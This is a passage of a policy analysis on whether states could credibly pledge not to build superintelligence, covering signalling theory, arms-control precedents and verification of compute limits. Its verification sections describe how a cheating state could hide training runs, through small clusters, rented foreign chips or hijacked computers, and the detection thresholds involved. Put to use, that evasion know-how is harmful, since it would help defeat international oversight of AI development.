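The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people gain bargaining power by visibly limiting their own choices. He imagined a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. If the seller knows about the bet, the buyer's refusal to go higher is believable, because he would lose the $5,000 by giving in. Schelling also noted that a company benefits from other people's right to sue it, since nobody would accept its promises otherwise. A state's pledge gives nobody a right to sue, so the state needs to face some other penalty for breaking its word.

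In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why rivals discount declarations by distinguishing signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and an honest state and a liar can send it equally easily. An index is evidence in itself, because the observer believes it is tied to what the state can do or wants to do. A speech renouncing superintelligence is a signal, while a half-empty data centre is closer to an index, though a determined deceiver can sometimes stage that too.

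James Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, which means accepting a loss now, whatever happens later, for instance by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them later if they break it, such as a public promise that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

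Fearon was mainly concerned with threats and commitments to fight, and his mechanism may work less well for restraint. Voters who would punish a president for backing down in a crisis might cheer one who resumed a race they wanted to win. Sinking costs is also a weak signal for a rich state, which could spend a billion dollars on a gesture whether or not it meant to keep its pledge. The best signal does more harm to a cheat than to an honest state. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors might be such a signal, because both kinds of state would risk losing trade secrets but only the cheat would risk getting caught.

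In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side could begin cooperation without trust by taking a series of small unilateral steps. The state announces each step beforehand, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival does, makes it easy to verify and invites the rival to respond. No single step is large enough to leave the state defenceless, and if the rival exploits one, the state answers in proportion and then resumes. A government following Osgood might publish details of its largest training runs in March, admit inspectors to one site in June and ask parliament for a ban in the autumn. The method's weakness is that a small step requires little sacrifice, so it gives the rival little evidence that the state is sincere.

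### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far an act should move a rival's estimate. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state's pledge is sincere. Let *a* be the share of sincere states that would take a certain step, and *b* the share of insincere ones. After seeing the step, the rival should believe:

P(sincere) = 0.3 × a / (0.3 × a + 0.7 × b)

If the initial estimate that a state is sincere is 30%, and 90% of sincere states and 80% of insincere ones would issue a bare pledge, then the pledge raises the estimate only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%.

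Suppose 60% of sincere states and 5% of insincere ones would open their largest computing sites to inspection. If the state does so, the estimated probability that it is sincere is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035), or about 84%. The 60% allows for honest governments that refuse to protect commercial or military secrets. Refusing would still lower the estimate for those governments to 15%.

| Rival's starting estimate | After a bare pledge | After the largest sites open | After a refusal to open them |
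|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 57% | 4% |
| 30% | 33% | 84% | 15% |
| 60% | 63% | 95% | 39% |

The invented percentages matter less than the ratio between *a* and *b*, which is 1.125 for the bare pledge and 12 for the open sites. If both kinds of state would take a step equally often, the ratio is 1 and the step does not change the estimate, however expensive or ceremonial it is.

The ratio can also fall below 1. A leader might demand chip controls in the same speech as its pledge. If a rival thinks 50% of sincere leaders would do this but 80% of insincere ones would, its estimate that the leader is sincere drops from 30% to 21%, so the rival trusts the leader less than if it had said nothing. The Global Times read Amodei in roughly this way.

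Inspection loses much of its value if cheating is easy. If an insincere state could move the forbidden work to smaller or foreign sites, perhaps 40% of insincere states would open their largest sites to inspectors, and the rival's estimate that the state is sincere would rise only to 39%. Osgood's small steps are stronger evidence than they look, provided they are independent of each other. Three steps, each twice as likely from a sincere state as from an insincere one, would together raise the rival's estimate from 30% to 77%. But a state that had planned a deception would probably fake all three, so the second and third would add less than this calculation assumes.

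In the simple model of a race where winning alone is worth 2 and joint restraint is worth 3, each government holds back once it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. If a rival initially put the chance that the pledging government would hold back at 30%, a speech would not raise that estimate above 50%, but the inspections would, assuming that sincere states keep their promises.

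### Leader, follower and bystander

A bare pledge from the United States would be more informative than one from any other country because it would surprise more people. But Beijing could reasonably wait to see what happened when American companies approached the pledge's limit. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. A leading country that pledges alone openly accepts the risk that its rivals will not slow down. If it also lets them keep buying ordinary chips, there is very little basis for the charge that it is trying to freeze its lead.

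China is slightly behind the United States in AI. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March. If the points come from a ranking based on users' votes, as in earlier editions, users would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. Euronews doubts that a country closing a gap would agree to slow down.

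A Chinese pledge would meet the same suspicion in Washington that Musk met in 2023, because a country that is behind gives up a system it can't yet build and gains if the leader slows down. China could send stronger signals than a speech. Officials could publicly contradict Alibaba's stated goal of building superintelligence, or publish an order that bars state-funded laboratories from pursuing it. Neither step would expose a trade secret. But Americans would still have little way to tell whether officials had also issued a private order contradicting the public position.

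States outside the race to build superintelligence have no lead to protect and no realistic prospect of catching up, so they can hardly be accused of stalling. For the same reason, the competing states learn little from their pledges. To send a credible signal, a state outside the race would have to give up something it has. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is developing a data-centre campus with American partners that is planned to draw five gigawatts. If it banned training superintelligence there and enforced the ban against those partners, it could lose investment, and both Washington and Beijing would notice.

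### A state that fears its own machine

The main reply to this objection is that a superintelligence nobody can control would destroy its builder along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would hold back whether or not its rivals believed it was sincere. Chinese commentators come close to this argument when they say that a "winner" can't escape AI's risks (for example, Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*), but they use it to call for cooperation, not restraint.

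The reply holds fully only if the government is nearly certain. Suppose each state values both holding back at 3, winning alone at 4, both succeeding at 1, and either a catastrophe or a rival's victory at 0. Let *c* be each state's chance of controlling what it builds, independent of the other's, and let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3q, and building is worth 4cq + c²(1 − q).

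| Chance of controlling what it builds | How likely the rival must be to hold back before restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any chance at all |
| 25% | More than 3% |
| 50% | More than 20% |
| 75% or higher | No level of trust is enough |

If there were no risk of losing control, a government with these values would build regardless of what its rival did. If the odds of keeping control were even, it would hold back even with fairly little trust in its rival. The table's values favor building, because they treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. A government that thought extinction was much worse would need less trust to hold back.

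Neither leading government seems to be at the top of this table. In an article republished by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a runaway system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. Officials who trust that plan would put *c* high. In *China is scared of AI*, the policy researcher Chan (2026) writes that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement but think the point of no return is far off, partly because they have less computing power. He sees no reason for them to agree to slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon. In Washington, Trump has blamed the warnings on "very negative forces", and Bessent has said that nothing else will matter if Beijing takes the lead.

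Even if a government's fear is real, its rival can't observe it directly. The rival hears the government say it is afraid, but Jervis thought a liar could send that kind of signal too. The government's actions at home when the fear is inconvenient, such as halting a profitable company's training run, are better evidence. The reply also doesn't explain why a frightened state should announce anything, since it could hold back in silence. An announcement helps only if it makes the rival more likely to hold back too, which again depends on whether the rival believes it.

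### Domestic law and allies

A pledge can also be useful to people other than rivals, even if neither Beijing nor Washington believes it. Ministries know what they may not fund, and companies have warning before they invest. Legislators can quote the pledge when they draft a ban, and allied governments can adopt the same wording.

But doubts about the rival also lead to objections at home. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge over China, Qi reports. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers that the United States started with about ten times China's computing power and that the safety rules people actually propose would reduce its advantage by perhaps 1–2%. Legislators can't take reassurance from that estimate about a full stop at the threshold of superintelligence, because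 it covers only rules on continuing development. The essay also quotes the campaign group PauseAI as asking mainly for a treaty that China would sign too.

Circulating a pledge first among American allies can strengthen the suspicion that it is meant to stall rivals. China Daily compared the coordination among the three American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and such a pledge would invite the same description. The states drafting it could reduce the problem by publishing the text for any state to join on equal terms and by leaving out chip controls.

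A domestic law answers the stalling objection better than a pledge does, because it ties the government's hands, in Fearon's sense of making it harder to back down later. An American president who wanted to resume development would have to persuade Congress to change the law or defy the courts, and Beijing would see either one. A Chinese law would reassure Americans less, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party, which would be the one breaking the law.

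## What happened to earlier one-sided arms pledges

The stalling objection predates AI. Since at least the 1950s, governments have announced that they would give up weapons, or ways of testing or using them, and their rivals usually suspected a trick. Some of these suspicions were fair, but a few of the pledges led to treaties or prompted dozens of other states to make the same promise.

### The nuclear test halts of 1958 to 1961

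On 31 March 1958 the Soviet parliament decreed that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons. Four days later, Khrushchev explained the terms to China's premier in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958). The halt covered every type of atomic and hydrogen weapon, and he invited the United States and Britain, then the only other nuclear powers, to join. If they kept testing, the Soviet Union would conclude that it could "no longer be bound" by its promise.

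When the Soviet Union promised in 1958 to stop nuclear testing, it had just finished an intensive series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that Moscow had promised to stop "in bold headlines" and reserved the right to resume "in small type". American officials thought the announcement was a shrewdly timed psychological step, according to The Press' *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* (1958). They were also thinking about publicity themselves, and the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records Eisenhower's remark that a proposed UN conference on a test ban might "make Khrushchev squirm".

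Eisenhower did not mention the conference in his reply, but he took up Khrushchev's reference to the "necessary international control" of a halt and suggested that experts from both sides work out what controls were needed. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a system for detecting tests was feasible. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the opening of negotiations on 31 October.

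Khrushchev then made the same complaint about the West that the Americans had made about the Soviet Union. He did so in answers to the newspaper Pravda, which Arkadev (1958) forwarded to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev objected that a year was exactly the time a country needed to prepare its next series. He counted more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July, and accused the West of using the Soviet halt to gain military advantages. He declared that these tests released the Soviet Union from its obligation. It resumed testing on 30 September, after a one-sided halt of six months.

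Eisenhower (1958) reported in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union had continued testing after the test-ban talks opened. He kept the American halt in place anyway, and the Soviet Union stopped testing after 3 November. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then went nearly three years without a test or a signed agreement. Eisenhower let the formal American commitment lapse at the end of 1959, promising only to announce any new tests beforehand. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

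The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so its engineers must have been working on it while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed testing, underground, on 15 September.

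Other countries could detect nuclear tests in the air within days, but they had trouble telling small underground tests from earthquakes. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

A superintelligence pledge could end as suddenly as the nuclear test moratorium did, since a state that holds back for years can keep its chips, staff and plans ready. More encouragingly, two governments that were trading propaganda in 1958 still arranged expert talks on detecting tests. The world learned of the first Soviet test of 1961 almost at once because of the explosion, but AI has no equivalent.

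### Gorbachev's halt, 1985 to 1987

In April 1985 the Soviet government proposed another halt to nuclear tests, and Americans could not tell whether it depended on their agreement. The version from the Soviet news agency Tass seemed unconditional, but a message to a Washington research group said the halt "could" begin "given the acceptance of other nuclear powers". The group's deputy director, a retired admiral, called the wording "troublesome", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

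On 29 July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. The halt was unconditional until 1 January 1986 and would continue after that only if the United States also refrained from testing, according to the statement that Safronchuk (1985) sent to the UN in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Gorbachev extended the halt several times although the United States kept testing, which was more than he had promised.

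President Reagan refused to join the Soviet test moratorium because he believed the United States lagged behind in perfecting sophisticated weapons, and he would accept a permanent ban only after the country had caught up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985) reports that he argued the United States needed to carry out tests the Soviets had already done. He invited Soviet observers to the Nevada test site, but Moscow did not accept. A year later the State Department still held that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

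American officials also doubted Gorbachev's motives. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the US service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that he had extended the halt mainly to impress Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Matlock (1986), in *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, proposed judging whether Moscow truly wanted to end testing by its willingness to work with Washington on better verification. Gorbachev had taken some steps in that direction. He raised the idea of international verification in November 1985, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported, and in the summer of 1986 his government let a private group of American scientists install seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

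This evidence did not change American policy, and it is hard to see how it could have, since officials could believe Gorbachev and still want the tests. The United States had conducted more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt when Moscow announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February.

Gorbachev declared another one-year halt to nuclear testing in October 1991. This time Congress halted American tests within a year, and states then negotiated a complete test ban, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. Gorbachev's second promise was not obviously more believable than his first, but by 1991 the Cold War was over and Washington had much less use for new warheads.

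The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing in 1985 is probably the most discouraging precedent for superintelligence, since even an honest pledge with inspectors would not persuade a rival to stop if it wanted superintelligence as much as Reagan wanted his tests. The two cases differ in the lead each side thought it had. Both superpowers had tested hundreds of weapons by 1985, and Reagan could list Soviet tests he wanted to match. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a state could not announce a halt just after finishing its own. It could still announce one just after training the world's best frontier model, and rivals would complain, as Reagan did, that it had stopped only once it was ahead.

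### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon declared that the United States would renounce lethal biological weapons and "all other methods of biological warfare", and would limit its research to defence, such as immunisation. The Pentagon would recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. The *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, sets no end date for the pledge and does not make it depend on what other countries do. Nixon relied on American intelligence agencies to watch for foreign programmes.

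Nixon justified renouncing biological weapons by saying they have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Campaigners against superintelligence could make almost the same argument. On the same day, Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept a stockpile for retaliation.

The public did not see all the terms. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a top-secret order of the same date, allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where it was needed for defence. It also excluded herbicides and riot-control agents, which American forces were using in Vietnam, from the promise on chemical weapons. The research exception was sensible, since nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown threat, but an outsider would have struggled to tell such work from a weapons programme.

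Nixon gave up a germ weapons programme that had just come to fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the United States did not need it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied for the decision, argued that the country already had nuclear weapons and that germ weapons would mainly help poorer countries threaten it. The United States therefore stood to gain if others copied the renunciation.

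Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks. Britain had already drafted a treaty, which the Soviet Union had resisted because it wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. In March 1971 Moscow dropped that demand, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's speech.

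Neither country fully complied. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against the president's order. The Soviet breach was much larger. Around the time the treaty was completed, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

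Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that American researchers were hiding their work better. The FBI may have encouraged this suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported in 2000 that it had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. If he was right, the FBI was undermining the president's pledge while the rest of the government carried it out.

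Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the case closest to a superintelligence pledge. He feared that people could not control the weapons, he needed an exception for protective research, and a treaty followed. The treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union broke it for almost two decades with little risk. The United States could survive these violations because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. If a country secretly built a superintelligence, its rivals might have no way to deter it, and might not get a second chance to discover the programme.

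### Anti-satellite missiles

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 trackable fragments through orbit. Five months later the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). Direct ascent means the missile flies straight from the Earth to its target. Vice President Kamala Harris called on every nation to join. The United States was the first space-faring nation to make the commitment, according to *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022).

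The American promise has no conditions that would release the United States from it and does not depend on other countries doing the same, but it covers very little. The United States may still own the missiles, test them without hitting anything, use them in war, and attack satellites with lasers or jammers. It had already shown in February 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and it operates more satellites than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris.

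In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain and South Korea made the same pledge within six months, and by the end of 2023, 37 countries had made it, including every member of the EU. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. India abstained, and Russia and China voted against, objecting that the resolution left states free to develop and keep the weapons.

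The 2022 pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests spread quickly among governments. But only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of these four, only the United States has made the pledge. No country appears to have carried out a destructive test since, though the pledge may not be the reason, because years also passed between tests before 2022.

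In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov made a similar promise, announcing that his country would not launch anti-satellite weapons as long as others, including the United States, held back. The pledge did not persuade President Reagan, whose administration was developing such a weapon and destroyed a satellite with it in September 1985. But it gave Congress a condition to write into law, and three months after the test Congress forbade further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium.

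States could copy the narrowness of the 2022 pledge. Radar operators in several countries can detect the breakup of a satellite, and nobody has to define a space weapon to decide whether it happened. The nearest equivalent is a promise not to train models above a stated FLOP limit, although outsiders cannot detect a training run by radar. Countries that could not build superintelligence anyway would sign most readily, as countries unable to destroy satellites did with the 2022 pledge. China's objection to the 2022 resolution would apply more strongly to a pledge that left a state free to build everything short of the forbidden system.

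### China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) promised that China would "never at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first and called for a world summit on banning them. The United States confirmed the explosion with its own detectors, according to the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964), but detectors could not verify the promise.

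The same Chinese statement contains an early version of the stalling objection. Beijing called the 1963 test ban treaty "a big fraud" that the three leading nuclear powers were using to try to consolidate their monopoly and tie other countries' hands. The three had done most of their testing in the air, while a country building its first bomb had yet to test. In 2026, China's commerce ministry made much the same complaint about Amodei's proposal.

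China has repeatedly promised for 62 years not to use nuclear weapons first. In 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft no-first-use treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) proposes new terms, including a right to withdraw like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no inspections. Other countries have adopted the idea only briefly or in part. The Soviet Union made the promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. India's 2003 version has an exception for biological and chemical attacks. The United States considered the policy in its 2022 nuclear review and rejected it as too risky.

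American doubts rest mainly on China's nuclear buildup. The Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese arsenal rose from 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2024, according to *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 620 warheads in January 2026 and reported that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields (Mahmud, *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*, 2026).

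The Pentagon also thinks China is learning to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's missiles land, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. Such a launch would keep China's no-first-use pledge if the warning of an attack were correct, but break it if the warning were false. Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, suggested in 2021 that China should review the policy, the South China Morning Post reported.

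None of this shows that China's no-first-use promise is false. A country that intends only to retaliate needs enough weapons to survive a first strike and get past missile defences, and it would want more of them as American defences improved. Chinese and American officials disagree about what would settle the matter. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that openness about intentions and policies matters most and that the no-first-use promise is the most meaningful form of transparency, according to Xinhua. An American analyst who worries about what China could do with its missiles learns nothing from hearing the promise again. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) traces the wider nuclear relationship to "widening perception gaps rather than deliberate strategic design".

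A bare pledge on superintelligence would have the same problem if the state that made it kept buying chips. Rivals would judge the pledge by the state's data centres, which it would also need for ordinary AI. China's case at least shows that a government can keep repeating an unconditional promise through changes of leader and wars on its borders. But China promised not to use a weapon it has, and its leader would have to order a nuclear attack to break that promise. A company could build superintelligence without any national leader deciding to break a pledge.

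### Why some spread and others did not

The table compares the pledges on the points that seem to have mattered most. It lists what the main rival's government said it wanted at the time, except for the secret Soviet programme.

| Pledge | Had its author just finished its own tests? | Could others see a breach? | Did the main rival still want what it forbade? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
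| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Yes | In the air, yes; underground, not always | Yes, until it finished its own series | Lapsed after six months; a joint moratorium followed |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Washington said so | Mostly | Yes | Lapsed after 18 months |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | No, but it had a working arsenal | No | Yes, in secret | A treaty in 1972, which Moscow broke |
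| US promise on anti-satellite tests, 2022 | It had tested in 2008 | Yes | Russia had tested five months earlier | 37 countries by the end of 2023; none of the other three testers |
| Chinese no-first-use promise, 1964 | It had just done its first | Only in a nuclear war | Yes | Still in force; no lasting unconditional copy |

Pledging to stop just after finishing one's own tests does less damage than the stalling objection suggests. Rivals complained about this timing in 1958 and 1985, but Eisenhower joined a halt once the United States had carried out the tests it had planned for 1958. The United States had also finished testing when it made its promise on anti-satellite missiles, and dozens of countries made the same promise. Those countries had no test series of their own to complete.

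A rival seems more likely to match a one-sided pledge when it no longer wants the weapon. This helps explain why Gorbachev failed in 1985 and succeeded in 1991, and why Andropov's pledge had no effect on Reagan. The ability to verify a pledge affected whether others complied more than whether they signed. Most governments accepted the ban on biological weapons without any means of checking it, and one of the most important signatories cheated. Other countries could join any of these pledges. Joining the 2022 promise required only an announcement, but fully joining Nixon's renunciation meant destroying stocks and accepting a treaty.

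Five episodes are too few to separate these causes, and historians have paid more attention to pledges by great powers than to lesser-known ones. But a pledge on superintelligence would start with two disadvantages, because companies in both leading countries want to build it and outsiders can't easily see them doing so. Nixon's example suggests that the first could change if governments came to see superintelligence as a danger to its owner, but it doesn't show how to solve the second.

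None of these pledges ended because someone showed the technology was safe. The test halts ended when a rival tested or when a government decided it had waited long enough. A treaty replaced Nixon's renunciation, and the other two pledges have no end date. A government that promised to wait for proof of control would have no arms-control precedent for deciding when the proof was good enough. The nearest model is the scientists' conditions for editing human embryos, but the scientists gave nobody the job of deciding whether those conditions had been met.

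The governments that made these pledges also controlled the weapons they gave up. Armies and state laboratories held the warheads, missiles and germ stocks, so Nixon could begin to carry out his promise to give up biological weapons by sending a memorandum to seven officials, six of whom ran departments or agencies that answered to him. An American president who pledged not to build superintelligence would have to stop private companies, which do not answer to the president. Stopping private laboratories from making biological weapons took an Act of Congress.

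## How rivals could check that a pledge is kept

Even after a government passes a law binding its companies, it has to convince rivals that the companies obey it. Rivals can learn a good deal without permission, but mostly about buildings and chips rather than the computations a pledge covers.

### What outsiders can see

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study, so intelligence agencies may do better. It also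 assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a determined government having a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity use is another clue, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Satellite images can show the transmission lines that feed the largest sites, but a foreign government would need utilities' help to get consumption records. The power drawn by 100 chips would not stand out among the loads of millions of ordinary businesses.

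Chip purchases are easier to trace because so few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

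Rivals can also test published models. If a model were much better than its developer's declared computing power could explain, they would suspect secret training or a better algorithm. They can't test a model that its developer keeps to itself.

### What stays hidden

In satellite images, a data centre training a forbidden model looks like one answering customers' questions. A company can also do the work on chips rented abroad, which a rival watching only the company's own sites would miss. Work on hijacked computers would leave no purchase record.

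Research on algorithms is harder still to detect. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, according to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips, which makes the research easier to notice.

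### The draft agreement, step by step

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to close these gaps. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues present the draft as what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice.

The coalition would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. It would set a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, because the public has copies of many of them that nobody can recall. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The run could use only approved techniques.

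Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and house it in a declared facility. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

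Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so a company with slow cables could run models for customers but not train them. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

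The research ban would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum in other member states.

A member could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to agree by consensus, and the council's only initial members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this rule would let either country veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it, and the inspected state has no vote. But Scher notes that no state has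 ever requested one.

### How long a breach would take

The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is:

days = limit in FLOP / (number of chips × speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Scher and colleagues assume H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, with 50% utilisation. This makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in this report's earlier estimates, which assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. At that rate, a single H100 would need 32 years to reach 10^24 operations. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters and to two higher limits, the 10^25 in the Sanders–Casar pause and the 10^27 that Miotti and Aguirre have each proposed.

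| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years | No |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years | No |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years | Unlikely |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Usually, unless its owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days | Yes, and it would be hard to hide |

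Newer chips shorten these times. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in about five days.

Rivals would therefore probably miss a breach of the draft's limit. A company with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could cross the limit in under two weeks. Rivals would know about a site with 10,000 chips, but it could cross the limit over a weekend with no outward change. Only a limit near 10^27 would force a cheat to use a site too large to hide, and rivals would still have to find out what that site was computing.

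Companies have trained many models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none of them is a superintelligence. If superintelligence takes 10^27 FLOP or more, a secret attempt would need about 100,000 H100s for four months, and intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing a new site of that size. But superintelligence might take less compute, which would make a secret attempt easier to hide.

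### What one state could do alone

A state can carry out much of the draft by itself, but it can't confirm its own honesty. The table separates the two.

| Measure | What one state can do | What takes a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Pass a law and enforce it | Confirming that no run exceeded it |
| Register of clusters | Publish their locations and sizes | Checking that the list is complete |
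| Tracking of new chips | Make sellers on its territory report their buyers | Following chips through foreign factories and resellers |
| Checks on chip use | Install slow cables and open sites to visitors | Inspectors whom the rival believes |
| Research limits | Ban the work and protect whistleblowers | Letting foreign officials interview researchers |
| Inspection of suspicious sites | Issue a standing invitation | A rival that accepts it |

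The partner can also be a non-governmental group. The Soviet Union admitted private American scientists with seismometers in 1986, and a state could similarly admit researchers from foreign universities to its data centres. A rival can also take some steps without the pledging state's consent, such as offering informants asylum and money. Scher points to the American financial regulator's programme, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

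If a country publishes a register on its own, its rivals learn how much computing it has and where to aim a cyberattack or a missile, and they might publish nothing in return.

### Commercial and military secrets

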